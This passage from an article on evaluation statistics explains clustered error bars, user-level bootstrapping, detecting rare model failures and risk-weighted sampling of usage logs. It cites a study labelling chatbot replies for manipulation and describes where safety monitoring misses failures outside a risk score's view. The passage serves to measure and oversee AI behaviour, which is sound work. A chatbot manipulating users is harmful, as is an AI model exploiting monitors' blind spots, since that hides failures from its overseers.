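The *user-level bootstrap* gives a similar answer by simulation. The evaluator draws 100 users at random from the log's 100, putting each one back before the next draw, so some users appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator keeps all the turns of every user drawn, calculates the failure rate, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. If one heavy user met eight failures, the 37% of resamples that leave that person out have a failure rate of only about 1%. The method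 also works for scores with no simple error formula, such as a Bradley–Terry ranking, where the evaluator would resample voters.

Both methods use the sampled users to estimate how much users differ from one another, so the sample needs a fair number of users. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of about 50 groups (here, users), from the econometricians Cameron and Miller. It adds that with 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to give a false positive 5% of the time do so 8–12% of the time.

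The number of users can overstate the sample size when a few of them dominate. Kish's effective sample size is a better guide. If each user is weighted by their number of turns, it equals $U/(1+\mathrm{CV}^2)$, where $U$ is the number of users and $\mathrm{CV}$ is the coefficient of variation of their weights. For the invented log's per-turn rate, the 100 users count as only 15. For a per-conversation rate in WildChat-4.8M, the 2.6 million addresses count as about 140. A per-user rate weights all users equally, so it avoids this problem when the evaluator has complete records for them.

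Small samples can make error bars too narrow even without heavy users. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of evaluations with known true scores. With 100 independent questions, the standard 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Clustered intervals were also too narrow in small samples. If no failures appear, both the standard formula and the bootstrap give an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never fails. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for independent questions and, for grouped questions, a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate.

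### 113 tests on four users

*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) shows how much the choice of unit can matter. The study covers 202 conversations between four German-speaking users and four chatbot services. These contain 11,639 pairs of a user message and a reply, and 79.1% of the pairs come from one user. An AI judge labelled each reply for manipulation and two related behaviours. Schessl tested whether 66 automatic measurements, such as how far a reply moved in meaning from the previous one, were associated with these labels.

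| How the analysis treats the data | Significant associations, of 113 tested |
|---|---|
| Every pair is independent | 67 |
| The same, after a correction for multiple tests | 65 |
| Resampling whole conversations | 35 |
| Resampling users | 26 |

All 35 associations that survived resampling by conversation are among the 65. A correction that adjusts only for similarity between neighbouring turns would have kept all 65. This suggests that lasting differences between conversations were the main reason the other 30 did not survive, although Schessl cautions that the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. One measurement's correlation with manipulation fell from 0.186 across all pairs to 0.024 after Schessl subtracted each conversation's averages.

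The user-level result is much less reliable. Four users are far too few, and because their shares are so unequal, they count as only about 1.6 users. The dominant user is also missing from almost a third of the resamples. Schessl therefore treats the figure of 26 as a rough check. Resampling users rejected 15 of the 35 and accepted six that were not among them. When Schessl left out the dominant user, only 13 of 40 apparently significant associations survived resampling by conversation.

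The stricter test also misses more real effects, so an association that fails it may still be real. Repeating the analysis on 36 unseen conversations gave some support to the correction. Of the 35 associations that had passed the stricter test in a separate set of 152 conversations, 10 were significant again in the same direction, compared with 2 of the 21 that had passed only the ordinary test. But the same user dominated both sets of conversations.

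The proportion of findings that fail also varies between datasets. Schessl ran similar tests on three public collections of conversations between people, each with at least 1,000 conversations. Resampling by conversation overturned none of 23 findings in the first, none of 11 in the second and one of 19 in the third. The labels in those collections did not persist from turn to turn, whereas those in the main study did, partly because its AI judge saw a summary of the whole conversation and its own five previous annotations. To get the most new information from each turn, evaluators should have the judge score turns separately.

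### Current guidance

Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends using clustered standard errors whenever questions come in related groups, and reporting the number of groups beside the number of questions. In results from Anthropic models, clustering multiplied the standard error by 3.05 for DROP, where many questions share a passage, but by 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test. For MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the factor was 1.88, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem.

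Miller recommends comparing two models on the same prompts by taking the difference between their scores on each prompt and clustering those differences. For a usage log, the clusters should be users. A user whose requests are hard for both models then adds little noise to the comparison, however much they write.

*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates clustered standard errors. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to comparisons of more than two language models. It uses a *mixed model*, a regression that estimates how much results vary between groups as well as within them.

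The US standards agency NIST also favours mixed models. Its February 2026 paper, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguished accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is less certain because the benchmark could have contained different questions. The same distinction applies to the users in a usage log. An operator who has judged every turn in last month's log knows that month's failure rate without sampling error, but needs error bars calculated at the user level to make a claim about future users. Mixed models, however, can estimate the wrong average when failure rates vary with how much people use the system, as can some other regressions.

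Clustering by user barely changes the error bars when few users appear more than once in the sample. Williams and colleagues' error bars for OpenAI's deployment simulation treat all replies as independent. That is probably close to right for 700,000 random turns from a service with hundreds of millions of users, although the team cannot check this without account identifiers.

### Behaviours too rare for a random sample

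Suppose a model does something dangerous in 3 of every 100,000 turns. A random sample of 100,000 independent turns has a 95% chance of containing at least one case, but it will contain only about three on average, too few to estimate the rate well. If the rate is below about 0.7 in 100,000, a sample of that size will probably contain no cases. An evaluator who finds no cases in such a sample can rule out rates above 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence.

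An evaluation is more likely to miss a rare behaviour when the cases are concentrated among a few users. Suppose the evaluator judges whole user histories totalling 100,000 turns, and each user who encounters the behaviour does so ten times. The sample then contains 0.3 affected users on average, and the chance of seeing any case falls from 95% to 26%.

Detecting an unknown behaviour takes more than one case. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 replies, they could then be 95% confident of catching every kind that occurs in more than 2.86 in 100,000 replies. At that rate, a behaviour would appear 20 times in the sample on average, with a small chance of appearing fewer than ten times. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure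 behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

Enlarging a random sample is a slow way to find rare behaviours. An evaluator would need to judge about 100 million turns to find 100 cases of a behaviour that occurs once in a million.

### Sampling likely failures on purpose

The alternative is to judge more of the turns that look risky, record how likely each one was to enter the sample, and use those probabilities to undo the distortion. Williams and colleagues suggest this as a future improvement to deployment simulation. Pinterest already works this way. Dobi and colleagues give each item a sampling weight of

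$$w=C^\nu\left(s^\gamma+\epsilon\right)$$

where $C$ is the item's number of views that day, $s$ is an existing safety model's risk score, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 ignores the score, and raising it concentrates the sample on risky items. The constant $\epsilon$ gives even an item with a score of almost zero some chance of selection. New items without a score get the day's median.

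An item's probability $p$ on each draw is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. A language model then judges whether each sampled item breaks the policy, setting $Y$ to 1 if it does and 0 if not. The estimated share of views that went to violating items is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum C\,Y/p}{\sum C/p}$$

with both sums running over the sample. The risk score affects which items the judge sees but not the verdict. For a chatbot, an evaluator could sample turns in the same way. Replacing $C$ in the estimator with 1 would give the per-turn rate, and replacing it with one over the user's total number of turns would give the per-user rate.

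Dobi and colleagues first tested the design on 300,000 simulated items, of which 0.5% broke the policy. Risk scores averaged 0.8 for violating items and 0.2 for the rest. This made violating items about four times as common in the sample as under sampling by views alone, and the intervals were narrower for the same number of labels. The gain in violating items was larger when Pinterest used the system. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, the system can usually detect changes of 5.0–6.5% in the weekly rate. Dobi and colleagues describe this as a best case because it assumes that errors on different days are unrelated.

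Pinterest's error formula also treats the draws as independent. That suits Pinterest, where one draw covers all of an item's views, but a chatbot evaluator would need to cluster by user. Persistent users write many of the risky prompts, so sampling by risk can concentrate the data in even fewer users. An estimate based on 120 failures has a relative standard error of about 9% if they come from 120 people, but about 29% if they come from 12 people with ten each.

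Pinterest's design and an ordinary log both over-represent some turns, but Pinterest chose its sampling probabilities and stored them. In a log, the probabilities depend on users' habits, and an evaluator has to reconstruct them from identifiers that may be missing. A red-team set made from past failures is also skewed towards risky prompts, but without recorded probabilities nobody can convert its failure rate into a rate for ordinary use.

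### When the risk score misses a kind of failure

Weighting corrects for a poor risk score only on average over many samples, and the estimate from any one sample can be far off. Suppose a service has 10 million turns and 300 failures, a rate of 3 in 100,000. A risk score flags 100,000 turns, which include 240 failures of a familiar kind. The score misses the other 60, which are of a new kind. The evaluator judges 50,000 flagged turns and 50,000 of the other 9.9 million, so each judged turn stands for 2 turns if it was flagged and 198 if it was not.

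The flagged half of the sample contains about 120 failures, which count as 240. What happens in the other half depends on luck.

| Failures of the new kind in the sample | Chance | Estimated failures per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 2.4 |
| One | 22% | 4.4 |
| Two or more | 4% | 6.4 or more |

The average over many samples is the correct 3.0, but any single sample is unlikely to give it. In the most common case the estimate is too low, and its 95% interval runs from about 2.0 to 2.8, which excludes the true rate. The evaluator can't detect this from the sample, because the standard error doesn't reflect the missing failures. Dobi and colleagues describe the opposite risk, that a few items with large weights can dominate a day's estimate when violations are rare. Their simulation doesn't test for a blind spot, because it draws the scores of all violating items from the same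 distribution.

Finding no failures in 50,000 unflagged turns rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate above 6 in 100,000 among such turns. The overall rate could be as high as about 8 in 100,000, and the evaluator should report this limit beside the estimate of 2.4 in 100,000. Only the randomly chosen part of the sample can reveal failures the score misses, so part of the labelling budget should always go to turns chosen without the score. Evaluators can also check the estimate when the score changes. When Pinterest updates its risk model, the team computes the estimate with both the old and the new scores and confirms that the two agree within their margins of error. If both scores miss the same failures, though, the two estimates will agree but be wrong.

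The judge's mistakes also matter more for unflagged turns. If it wrongly marks one harmless turn in 10,000 as a failure, the 50,000 unflagged turns will produce about five false alarms. Each counts as 198 failures, so together they add almost 10 per 100,000 to the estimate, more than three times the true rate. But five turns are easy to check by hand, and a human should review every failure with a large weight.

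Sampling by risk also cannot find failures that no logged conversation would trigger. Williams and colleagues point out that a new model may have abilities that people never tried to use with the old one. If the old prefixes do not trigger a failure, it has zero probability of entering the sample, and reweighting cannot correct for that.
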